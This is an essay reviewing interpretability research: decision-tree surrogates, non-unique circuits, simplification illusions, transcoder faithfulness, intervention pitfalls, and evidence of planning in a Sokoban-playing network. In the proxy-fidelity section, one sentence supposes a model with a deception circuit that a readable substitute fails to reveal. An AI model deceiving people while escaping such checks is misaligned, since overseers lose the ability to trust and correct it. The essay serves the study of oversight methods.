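Most disagreements about surrogates concern imperfect ones, but even a tree that agrees with the network in every possible state reveals less about the network's features than one might hope. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) shows that such a tree always exists for a common type of network, and the paper's construction also shows why the tree has this limitation.

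A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. For any given state, each unit in a ReLU network is therefore either on or off. Take a network with one hidden layer, input $x$ and weight matrices $W_0$ and $W_1$, leaving out constant terms. If $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off, the output is

$$f(x) = W_1 D\, W_0\, x$$

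As long as the same units stay on, $D$ doesn't change and the network is a weighted sum of its inputs. The equivalent tree goes through the units in order, testing whether each one's weighted sum is positive. In a deeper network, the results for one layer determine which weighted sums to test in the next. Each path ends in a leaf with a linear formula for the outputs, and a policy network takes the action with the highest output.

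The decision tree for a network with $m$ hidden units can have $2^m$ leaves. Aytekin notes that a first layer with 64 units gives $2^{64}$ branches, about 18 billion billion, though many of them may be impossible or redundant. He trained a tiny network to compute $y = x^2$, and its tree had 16 leaves. Some tests were redundant, such as checking whether $x$ is below 0.32 on a path where it was already known to be below −1.16. Removing these tests left 5 leaves, and he could see from them that the network had not learned that the function is symmetrical.

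That is a discovery about the function the network computes, but such discoveries are harder to make for larger networks. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, built a faster conversion and extended it to more kinds of network. Each test in their trees combines several inputs, and they concede that the trees may be too complex to understand, so they use them to calculate how much each input matters. They still expect scaling problems with images. The trees are large partly because they have to repeat in every branch the weights that a network stores once. Jaakkola and Lee, in *Locally Constant Networks*, prove that $M$ neurons are enough to represent a tree with $2^M$ leaves, because the branches share parameters.

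Even a small, exact tree can fail to identify a network's features. For example, two networks can both output the larger of two non-negative numbers, $x$ and $y$, using different hidden units. One adds the units $x$ and $\max(0, y-x)$, and the other adds $y$ and $\max(0, x-y)$. After pruning, both have the same tree, which checks whether $y$ is greater than $x$ and outputs the larger number. But when $x$ is smaller than $y$, a probe can read $x$ from the first network's hidden units, while no probe can recover it from the second's, which are $y$ and 0.

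Aytekin's unpruned tree records which of the network's units are on, but only because he builds it from the weights. A tree fitted to actions has no such connection to the units.

### Clock and pizza networks

Those two networks are artificial, but Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported a similar split in networks trained on modular addition. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock face, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. They trained small transformers to add two numbers $a$ and $b$ on a clock with 59 positions instead of 12.

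Both kinds of network they describe begin by placing each number on a circle, at the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w$ sets the spacing. In the "clock" algorithm, the network adds the two angles, which requires multiplying coordinates of one point by coordinates of the other. It then scores each possible answer $c$ by how close it is to the resulting angle:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

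In the "pizza" algorithm, the network averages the two points instead. Their midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line through the center whose direction depends only on $a+b$, so the network can find the answer by working out which pair of opposite slices the midpoint falls in. This needs only absolute values, which ReLUs compute easily. The midpoint's distance from the center depends on how far apart the two numbers are, and the scores inherit that dependence:

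$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The pizza algorithm cannot distinguish between the sums of pairs of numbers that are opposite each other on the circle, because the midpoint of every such pair is the center. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so the algorithm cannot tell their sums, 8 and 10, apart. Trained networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

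Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the algorithms apart. They removed all but one circle from a network with constant attention (attention is the part of a transformer that lets it multiply information from different inputs). Its overall accuracy fell to 32.8 percent, and its accuracy at particular differences between $a$ and $b$ fell to zero, as the pizza formula predicts. With three circles, it was 91.4 percent accurate. A network with ordinary attention was 100 percent accurate with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle did not depend on the difference between $a$ and $b$. On each isolated circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, and the clock formula accounted for about 75 percent.

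Some of this evidence came from the output scores, and recording only the final answers would have lost it. Similarly, a surrogate fitted to a network's action values can preserve differences that a surrogate fitted only to its chosen actions would lose. But isolating a circle required changing the network's weights.

Later work challenges the claim that the two networks differ. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats clock and pizza as two implementations of one abstract algorithm. In this account, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of similar candidates, and the network combines these sets to find the one answer they share. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examines one clock and one pizza network from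 the original study, looking at the inputs to groups of neurons in the first layer after attention. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99 percent of the variation, and the points formed the disc that the pizza algorithm predicts. The paper concludes that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

They did find a different shape in networks that receive the two embedded numbers side by side instead of added together. In those networks the points formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which took four dimensions to describe. The disc is a flattened version of the torus, so whether the two kinds of network compute sums in the same way depends on how much detail the description includes. The clock and pizza example is therefore weaker evidence that training produces different algorithms for one task than it seemed in 2023. If similar networks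 do tend to converge, knowing how one of them works helps predict how the others work. But that tendency gives no reason to think that a decision tree built by splitting recorded states works like the network it imitates, because the tree is not a similar network. The dispute is also awkward for mechanistic explanation, since researchers examined the same trained networks and described them differently.

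### Vocabulary and memory

A surrogate is also limited to the quantities the analyst chooses to describe the agent's situation, and more data of the same kind does not remove this limit. Marr points out that every way of representing information makes some facts explicit and others harder to see. Decimal notation, for example, makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of 10 but hard to see whether it is a power of 2, and binary does the reverse. A decision tree can only test the quantities that someone supplies, such as the sprite positions and velocities in Sieusahai and Guzdial's Atari study.

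On the ring, this choice alone can make a table look like a counting program. Suppose the researcher records program A's actions and gives the tree the number of steps to the goal in each direction instead of cell numbers. The best tree then has one test, which chooses a step down if the way down is shorter and a step up otherwise. This tree agrees with A in every state but reads like a description of B, because the researcher supplied the step counts as inputs.

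The other limit is that a tree over the current observation has no memory. It must give the same action whenever the observation is the same, but a policy may also use what it observed earlier. Suppose a robot sees a red or a green light at the entrance to a corridor, moves forward nine times, and then has to turn left if the light was red and right if it was green. The junction looks the same either way. If the colors are equally common, the best such tree matches a policy that always turns correctly on all nine forward moves and half of the turns. It agrees with the policy on 95 percent of actions but takes the wrong turn in half the episodes.

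Adding earlier observations to the tree's inputs can make its actions match the network's. Aytekin shows that a recurrent network, which passes information from each step to the next, is also equivalent to a tree, but one that takes the entire history of inputs. With 64 units and ten steps, that tree could have $2^{640}$ branches before pruning. In the corridor, a much smaller tree would be enough, since the only earlier observation it would need is the light. But that tree wouldn't show what the network stores between the entrance and the junction. The network might store the color and choose a direction at the junction, or it might choose at the entrance and store the direction.

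### Agreement on answers and agreement on reasons

Equally accurate models can rely on different features. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes this as the Rashomon effect, a name the statistician Leo Breiman gave it in 2001. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured something similar in eleven language models. They asked whether a language model with public weights can stand in for one whose weights are secret, so their surrogates were language models rather than simple models fitted to a network.

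Their main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each about a short passage. For each model, they calculated the log-odds of one answer over the other, which measures how strongly the model favors it. They then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed. These changes, called the model's attributions, show which sentences its answer depends on. For every pair of models, they calculated $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's numbers explained by a straight-line fit to the other's.

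| Questions included | Agreement in predictions (median $r^2$) | Agreement in attributions (median $r^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Over all questions, the models agreed more in their answers than in their attributions to sentences. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, agreement in attributions fell to 0.168. But the table also shows that much of the agreement in answers came from the models getting them right. Among questions with the same correct answer, the gap between the two kinds of agreement mostly disappears, and where both models were right, agreement in attributions is higher.

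Among the models with accessible weights, similar internals were poor evidence that two models relied on the same sentences. Agreement in predictions was 0.650. Agreement was higher in how much attention the models paid to each sentence (0.904) and in how much their internal representations changed when a sentence was removed (0.843), but it was only 0.201 in whether those changes pointed toward one answer or the other. In the typical pair, one model's attention patterns explained less than 1 percent of the variation in the other's attributions.

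Action agreement probably has the same weakness as the pooled predictions. Any competent lander fires its main engine when it is falling fast near the ground, so two landers will agree there even if they respond to different inputs. Changing the inputs, as Sieusahai and Guzdial did in their swap test, gives a better comparison. Chlenski and colleagues found that surrogates can do well on such a comparison when a single piece of evidence dominates. In the third of questions where one sentence most strongly supported the surrogate's answer, a Qwen model identified the sentence in the passage that most influenced GPT-4o 82 percent of the time, against 29 percent by chance. On the remaining questions, it did so 47 percent of the time.

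### Rudin's objection and the defense of idealization

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 against explaining opaque models after the fact in high-stakes decisions. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, quote her complaint that such methods "do not provide enough detail to understand what the black box is doing". She argued that a simple model used to explain the original must be wrong about it somewhere unless it is completely faithful, in which case nobody would need the original. Rudin therefore recommends using models that people can understand from the start. Bastani and colleagues' verified Pong tree fits that advice because they meant it to play the game in place of the network.

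Kästner and Crook add that post-hoc methods do not show how a network's internal structure turns inputs into outputs, so they give little basis for predicting what it will do in new contexts. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Correctly highlighting the label as the important part of the image would not have explained why a label could outweigh the fruit. Researchers found an explanation in CLIP's neurons, some of which responded both to images of a thing and to its written name.

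The philosopher Will Fleisher defended post-hoc methods in 2022 by comparing them to idealized models in science. Useful explanations leave things out and even include deliberate falsehoods, so a surrogate is not a bad explanation just because it is not fully faithful. For example, physicists explain a gas in a bottle by its temperature and pressure, without an equation for each particle, as Marr noted for a different purpose. Fleisher's defense is also a reply to Rudin's dilemma, because an error matters only if it affects the answer to the question someone is asking.

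Whether the one-test tree leaves out anything important depends on the question. The tree is enough to predict which way program B will step while the goal stays at 0, but it lacks the information needed to predict what B will do when the goal moves. Physicists know roughly when the simple gas laws break down because they have tested gases at high pressure and low temperature. A researcher with a tree fitted to recordings from one goal position doesn't know whether it will still predict B's steps at other positions until someone moves the goal.

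## The case that mechanistic explanations are underdetermined too

A surrogate may not show how a network computes its actions, and some researchers doubt that looking inside the network solves this problem. A mechanistic explanation also depends on a limited set of tests, and several incompatible explanations can pass all of them. Researchers usually simplify a network's internals before interpreting them, and the simplified version can go wrong off-distribution, as a decision-tree surrogate can.

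### Six circuits in a four-unit network

A mechanistic explanation often identifies a circuit, the units and connections that produce a certain behavior. A common test is to remove everything else and check whether the behavior remains. Several circuits can pass this test, even in a network small enough to work through by hand.

Suppose a network takes two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and has to answer yes if exactly one of them is 1 (the XOR function). It has four ReLU units,

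$$a = \max(0, x+y), \quad b = \max(0, x+y-1), \quad c = \max(0, x-y), \quad d = \max(0, y-x)$$

and answers yes when $a - 2b + c + d > \tfrac{1}{2}$. Without $c$ and $d$, the network checks whether at least one input is 1 but not both. Without $a$ and $b$, it checks whether the first input is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. Each pair gives the right answer for all four combinations of 0 and 1. Of the 16 possible subsets of the units, six do so, counting the full network.

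Testing unusual inputs doesn't show which pair is the better explanation. For $x=2$ and $y=0$, the full network outputs yes, as do $c$ and $d$ alone, while $a$ and $b$ alone output no. For $x=2$ and $y=1$, the full network outputs no, which matches $a$ and $b$ instead. The network adds the two methods, but a search that stopped at the first circuit to pass the test could return either pair as the mechanism.

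Méloux and colleagues carried out a systematic version of this exercise in 2025. They trained very small networks on Boolean functions so that they could list and test every candidate explanation. They tried both of the usual strategies, and neither gave a unique answer. When they looked for a circuit first and then interpreted its units as logic gates, they found several circuits that reproduced the same behavior, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they proposed an algorithm first and then looked for it in the network, several algorithms matched, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the result as showing that all these explanations can meet the field's current criteria at once.

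In 2026 a forum writer with the pseudonym unruly abstractions asked whether inputs and outputs alone could identify the best circuit in a small XOR network. Circuits 34 and 44 both matched the network on the four standard inputs. Neither noisy inputs nor inputs far outside the usual range, such as 0 and 10, separated them. The writer then trained another network without noise in its training data. The same tests separated some of its circuits but ranked them inconsistently, with one circuit more robust to noise and another better on distant inputs.

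### Different circuits in language models

Networks this small might be a special case. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) looked for the same problem in three small language models, using two-step questions such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a prompt that asked only for the first step, in this example the country. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer (here, France) to the final one (Paris). Random sets of 12 neurons never had this effect.

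Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the twelve neurons. The smallest subset that changed the preference had between one and eight neurons, depending on the case. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each sufficient, so either could have been described as the neurons that produce the answer. Such pairs were more common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for low confidence after seeing some of the data.

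Two different circuits can implement the same algorithm. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each model had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by producing D after "A B C D … A B C". They varied how common the words were and repeated each extraction three times. The circuits' connections differed, even between repeated runs with equally common words. But connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones. In every model but the smallest, a core of connections shared across most conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the extraction method returns one of many interchangeable circuits for the same computation.

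To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another, and confirmed in six of them that the two rules relied on different components. The tests then showed that the circuits differed in function as well as structure. This makes the main result more reassuring for mechanistic explanation, because a claim about what a network computes can hold even when it is unclear which connections compute it. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the researcher's choices of analysis within defensible limits and found circuits that it describes as not functionally interchangeable. Reasonable choices of method may therefore lead to different accounts of the computation itself.

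### Simplified internals and unfamiliar inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) report the main experiment on simplified internals in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers on sequences of brackets in which every opening bracket needs a closing one of the same type, as in ([]){}. The sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. They tested the models on predicting a closing bracket at least ten positions after its partner.

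The networks had two layers. The first seemed to compute how deeply nested each position was, and the second used that depth to find the most recent unmatched bracket. The second layer did this through attention, which compares a list of numbers at the current position, called a query, with a list at each available position, called a key. The better a key matches the query, the more information the network takes from that position.

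Researchers often reduce such lists to the few dimensions along which they vary most, because people can plot and interpret those. Friedman and colleagues did this to the second layer's keys and queries, then ran the network with the reduced versions. In a separate test, they kept the original keys and queries but made the second layer take information only from the best-matching position.

| Test sentences | Original network | Keys and queries cut to four dimensions | Attention only to the best match |
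|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar bracket structures | Perfect accuracy | Nearly 100% the same predictions | Close match to the original |
| New structures, familiar depth | Near-perfect accuracy | Clear divergence from the original | Close match to the original |
| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% accuracy | Clear divergence from the original | Slightly more accurate than the original |

The four-dimensional version kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, but lost finer distinctions that the network needed for new structures. Someone who tested it only on familiar structures would have thought it an almost perfect account of the network's attention. An eight-dimensional version also failed at depths 11 and 12 in some cases that the original network handled correctly.

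The version that attended only to the best match was misleading in the opposite direction, because a researcher using it would have expected the network to generalize better than it did. On deeper nesting, the original network sometimes found the right bracket but also gave too much attention to others, and removing that extra attention improved the answers. Simplification therefore has no consistent bias that a researcher could correct for.

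Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified attention matched the original less well on other programming languages, especially when the next character belonged to a name used earlier. Simplifying a single attention component reduced agreement on those names to 75 percent in Java and to as little as 61 percent in other languages. There was no clear gap for more deeply nested Java code, perhaps because nearby text is often enough to predict the right bracket. These networks were still small. Fitting the simplification to more varied data might have narrowed the gaps, but it might not have closed them, because a feature can matter for generalization while accounting for little of the variation in the activations.

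### The proxy fidelity problem

In larger models, researchers often study a more readable substitute for part of the network. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. A transcoder uses such features to predict a layer's output from its input, so it stands in for the layer's computation. Barez and colleagues call the difficulty of telling whether such a substitute has learned the original's mechanism or merely reproduced its behavior the proxy fidelity problem. Decision trees face the same objection. If researchers search a substitute for a circuit that produces deception and find none, the original model may still have one.

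Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a small example. The original layer takes the absolute value of each input separately, $|x_i| = \max(0, x_i) + \max(0, -x_i)$. Olah trained a transcoder to imitate it on random inputs, but made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, appear 5 percent of the time. The transcoder learned a feature that recognizes $p$ and outputs $p$:

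$$p \cdot \max(0,\; \lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, for instance, this gives the correct output at $p$. But if the first input rises from 1 to 1.1, the feature raises the first three outputs to 1.1, while the original layer raises only the first. The transcoder memorized an example that the layer had not, because using one feature for $p$ is sparser than using three. Olah largely removed the memorized feature by also training the transcoder to match how the layer's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. He presents this as a preliminary result in a toy problem.

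A different distortion would matter more for claims about planning. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports, again in a toy model with a known mechanism, that transcoders spanning several layers can turn a computation with many successive steps into a sum of one-step computations. The explanation then matches the behavior but leaves out the intermediate steps. Barez and colleagues suggest testing a substitute with matched interventions, which means making corresponding changes in it and the original and comparing the effects.

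### Interventions that create unnatural states

One problem with interventions is that they can put a network into a state it never enters naturally. Suppose that a network's natural states for one kind of input fill a disc of radius 1. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1), both on the disc's edge, produces (1, 1), which is outside the disc at about 1.41 from the center. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that exhaustive swaps of this kind eventually leave the natural range unless it is shaped like a box aligned with the coordinates. The paper also measures such departures in three common intervention methods used on real models.

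The effect can mislead a researcher even when the experiment seems to succeed. In one of Grant and colleagues' constructed examples, a network labels an input A if any of three units is active, and B otherwise. Natural A inputs activate the first or second unit, but never the third. The researcher adds the average difference between A states and B states to a B state, and the label changes to A as expected. But in one of the two cases, it changes only because the third unit has become active. The result appears to confirm an account of how the network recognizes A, but the network never uses the third unit to recognize a natural A input.

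Yavuz found something similar in a trained language model that answered questions about capitals by choosing between two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right option by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their activations were nearly the same for every question and far from zero, so zeroing them had removed a constant signal that the model relied on, and nothing specific to the answer. Without the replacement test, the 27 percent drop would usually count as good evidence that the neurons carry information about the answer.

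Some unnatural states are harmless. If later layers ignore the direction in which an intervention pushes the activations, the push doesn't affect a claim about the network's output. Grant and colleagues also reduced the departures from natural states in a language model by penalizing them, without making the interventions less accurate. They caution that a hidden route could still become active when the departures are smaller.

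### Whether large networks have short explanations

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) raises a more general objection. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might take up less than a kilobyte, a billionth as much. The commentary argues that if such a short explanation were accurate, a far smaller model could probably have done the same job. It cites the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved long ago. A short explanation would also leave out unusual cases, where the risks often are.

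Friedman and colleagues' results support the point about unusual cases, since their simplified networks lost details that mattered mainly on unfamiliar inputs. The argument about size is less convincing when an explanation covers only one behavior. A model may take terabytes to store and still use a short procedure to match brackets. Many reinforcement learning agents are also much smaller than that. If the argument does apply to a network, it applies equally to a readable decision tree meant to explain the whole policy.

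### What interventions can rule out

Defenders of mechanistic explanation can accept much of this and reply that internal interventions still rule out accounts that behavioral evidence cannot, as with the two programs on the ring. If only $a$ and $b$ mattered in the four-unit XOR network, changing $c$ would have no effect. But with both inputs at 0, setting $c$ to 1 makes the network answer yes. Setting $a$ to 1 likewise refutes the claim that only $c$ and $d$ matter. Both values are ordinary for those units, but no natural input produces them in that combination, so even this simple test uses an unnatural state.

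Interventions also helped distinguish the two XOR circuits that behavior could not separate. *Poking and Editing the Circuits* changed units that a circuit shared with the full network and compared the effects. Circuit 34 followed the network slightly more closely than circuit 44 did. Extreme changes to units outside the circuits disrupted the behavior that both were supposed to explain, so neither circuit was as self-contained as it had seemed. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* swapped activations between runs on different inputs, either in the circuit or in the rest of the network. Swapping the circuit's activations left several candidates tied, but swapping the rest clearly favored circuit 34. However, versions of circuit 34 with different connections between the same units still received identical scores.

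A theorem limits how much such tests can establish. To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers fit a map from its activations to the algorithm's variables. They then change the activations that supposedly encode a variable and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions it can match any network to any algorithm for the same task. In their experiments, such maps passed 100 percent of intervention tests on language models with random weights. These models had learned nothing, so the success came from the flexibility of the maps, as can happen with overly flexible probes.

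Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this result but assumes that networks encode information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always. The map's complexity is still informative. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps were enough as training progressed, which suggests that training had changed something real inside the models. An intervention result should therefore come with a description of the map and, ideally, the result of fitting an equally flexible map to an untrained network.

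Agreement among several methods supports an explanation when the methods could have disagreed. Yavuz's neurons passed the test that replaced their activations with zeros but failed the one that used activations from other questions, and that failure was more informative than another success with zeros would have been. Explanations can also improve as researchers compare them. Barez and colleagues describe how one team explained networks trained on group operations, a family that includes modular addition. A second team called that account incomplete and offered another, and a third found both incomplete and proposed a framework that covers them. Each account came from careful analysis, but passing the tests available at the time did not make it final.

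The reply works against particular rival explanations. Interventions can show that a network's action depends on an internal variable, or that a proposed circuit leaves out something important, and matching the network's behavior on ordinary inputs can't show either. But interventions don't establish that the remaining explanation is the only one, and Barez and colleagues leave open whether researchers should expect a unique description. They recommend stating which components a search covered instead of reporting that a mechanism is absent. It is also easier to show that changing a variable changes an agent's behavior than to show what the variable represents, so researchers can still disagree about what a channel in a maze-solving network represents after experimenting on it.

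## Whether behaviour can show that an agent plans

An agent plans if it chooses actions by evaluating possible future sequences of them. The claim that an agent plans is therefore about how it computes its actions, and anyone who relies on a surrogate has to explain how behavior could support that claim. The best-studied case is a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Researchers first argued from its behavior that it plans, and later researchers examined its activations and weights.

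### Behavioral tests in Sokoban

In Sokoban, an agent walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. It cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks on levels with four boxes. Their best design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), is a recurrent network whose three layers run three times before each action. They gave it no model of the game's rules and no search procedure, and trained it only on reward.

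Guez and colleagues took a "behaviourist approach" to planning, looking for three signs: the agent copes with new situations, learns from few examples, and does better when it has more time to compute. They did not want to define planning by an agent's inner workings, and asked whether such a definition should exclude a network that had learned to emulate a planner almost perfectly.

The DRC showed all three. After a billion training steps it solved 99 percent of levels it had not seen, while a network with built-in simulation of future moves solved 84 percent. When the DRC trained on only 10,000 levels, the gap between its performance on familiar and new levels was 6.5 percentage points, compared with 33.5 points for a smaller version. Its performance fell by only 3.5 percent on levels with seven boxes. When the trained agent was forced to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of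 a level, it then solved about 5 percent more of the medium-difficulty levels.

Giving the agent extra thinking time is the most interesting of these tests, because nothing on the board changes while the agent stands still. The network must be computing something useful in that time, though not necessarily a plan. Suppose it scores every square by its distance to the nearest free target and has learned never to push a box into a corner without a target. It could work out the distances by passing numbers from each square to its neighbors, which takes many rounds on a winding level. The extra time would allow more rounds and so improve its play, even though it never formed a sequence of moves. Such rules would also carry over to new levels, since the levels all come from the same generator and share many local patterns.

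### Reading plans from the activations

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a DRC agent. They define an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They examined each condition separately.

The researchers guessed that the network would represent a plan square by square, using two concepts. One is the side from which the agent will next enter the square, and the other is the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. The value of each is up, down, left, right or never. The correct values depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could assign them only after an episode had ended.

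Each layer of this agent keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. A linear probe that reads those 32 numbers and scores five values has only 160 weights, far too few to solve a level itself. These probes did much better than control linear probes trained on the raw contents of the square. Adding the neighboring squares to the input helped the control probes considerably but hardly helped the probes trained on activations. The network therefore seems to store what will happen at a square in the activations for that square.

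When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded values as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths changed before the agent moved. In one level, the arrows first traced a direct route that could not work and then a longer one that could. In another, the path from a box switched to a different target. Several paths often grew at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets, which resembles bidirectional search. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the decoded plan became steadily more accurate over the 15 extra rounds of computation.

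This is good evidence that the network forms plans, but weaker evidence that it evaluates them. The revisions come from selected examples, which Bush and colleagues call suggestive. A process that fills in better guesses as information spreads across the board would also replace bad paths with good ones, without evaluating them as plans.

To test whether the plans influence actions, they built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the direction for a suitable move to the square where the long route begins. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tried this on 200 levels where the agent had two routes and 200 where a box did, and compared the results with those from random directions of similar size.

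| Layer changed | Agent's route, trained probe (%) | Agent's route, random direction (%) | Box's route, trained probe (%) | Box's route, random direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random directions often sent the agent the long way too, so the raw success rates overstate the effect, though the difference is still large in most cases. Many of the altered squares were some way ahead of the agent, so the network was using information about later moves to choose earlier ones. A rule that responds only to the agent's surroundings has no such information to alter.

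The levels were hand-made for this purpose. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tried similar changes on difficult standard levels with another DRC. Their probe predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with over 90 percent accuracy. Changing the direction that the probe read for a box changed the actual push to match in 49.3 percent of cases. Many of the failures involved pushes that would have trapped the box. The success rate was 82.5 percent when they counted a case as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without trapping the box.

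### How the network builds a path

Probes can show that a plan is present without showing how the network makes it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went on to examine the network's weights. The network has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel is a grid of activations laid out like the board. They inspected all 96 channels and found 59 that they call path channels. For example, a high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will move right.

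The weights between channels take the form of kernels, small grids that compute a square's new activation from the activations around it. In outline, the network builds a plan like this:

1. Kernels that respond to the image of the board start short path segments next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. Other kernels extend each segment by one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path tends to turn only when something blocks it.
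3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which stop the path.
4. The extension kernels also carry these negative activations back along the path. This erases the last few moves and lets an alternative grow from an earlier square.
5. Where two directions compete on the same square, the stronger activation suppresses the weaker.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested several parts of this account. Erasing what the path channels had carried over from the previous step cut the number of solved levels by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 percent, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3 percent. To test the pruning, they took cases where a path had faded next to a square with negative activation and made that activation positive. The path then survived in 85.1 percent of cases in channels for distant moves, but in 48.9 percent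 in channels for imminent moves, where other mechanisms also suppress paths.

The account also explained why the network could not solve zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 squares, which was that activations faded along very long paths. This suggested strengthening the weights that maintain the paths, and multiplying them by 1.2 let the network solve levels of up to 25 by 25. A description of the agent's moves could have shown where it failed, but not which weights to change.

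Another experiment examined the network's apparent preference for short routes. The researchers gave it two unfinished paths for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each path was two squares from completion, the network chose the longer one. When the longer path needed three more squares and the shorter needed two, it chose the shorter. The network therefore favors the path that connects quickly and strongly, which in ordinary play is usually the shorter one. Someone who saw only its moves would reasonably conclude that it compares route lengths.

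The remaining disagreement about whether all this amounts to planning is mostly about how strictly to define "evaluate". In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that their DRC does not search by giving each candidate plan a value and picking the best. They could not find such values with a probe, and the benefit of extra thinking did not track how much work a standard search algorithm needed. The 2025 study describes competing paths whose activations work somewhat like values, rising when a path reaches a target and falling when it hits a wall. This is a crude way of predicting consequences, so the network plausibly meets all three of the conditions that Bush and colleagues set.

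The account does not explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, or why small changes to a level sometimes alter its plan. But Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main structures in four more networks they trained separately, so the mechanism is not specific to one training run.

### Walking in circles

One behaviour of the DRC would be hard to represent in a surrogate. Early in some levels, the agent walks in a circle and returns to its starting square without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles and found that most began within the first five steps. They suspected that the agent was gaining time to complete its plan.

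Several of the tests needed only behavioral evidence. Forcing the agent to stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75 percent of the early cycles. When made to stand still for the length of a cycle instead of walking it, the agent then followed its original route for at least 30 steps in at least 60 percent of levels. New agents trained with an idle action that carried a smaller penalty than moving replaced much of the walking with idling, but the total time they spent on cycles and idling stayed about the same.

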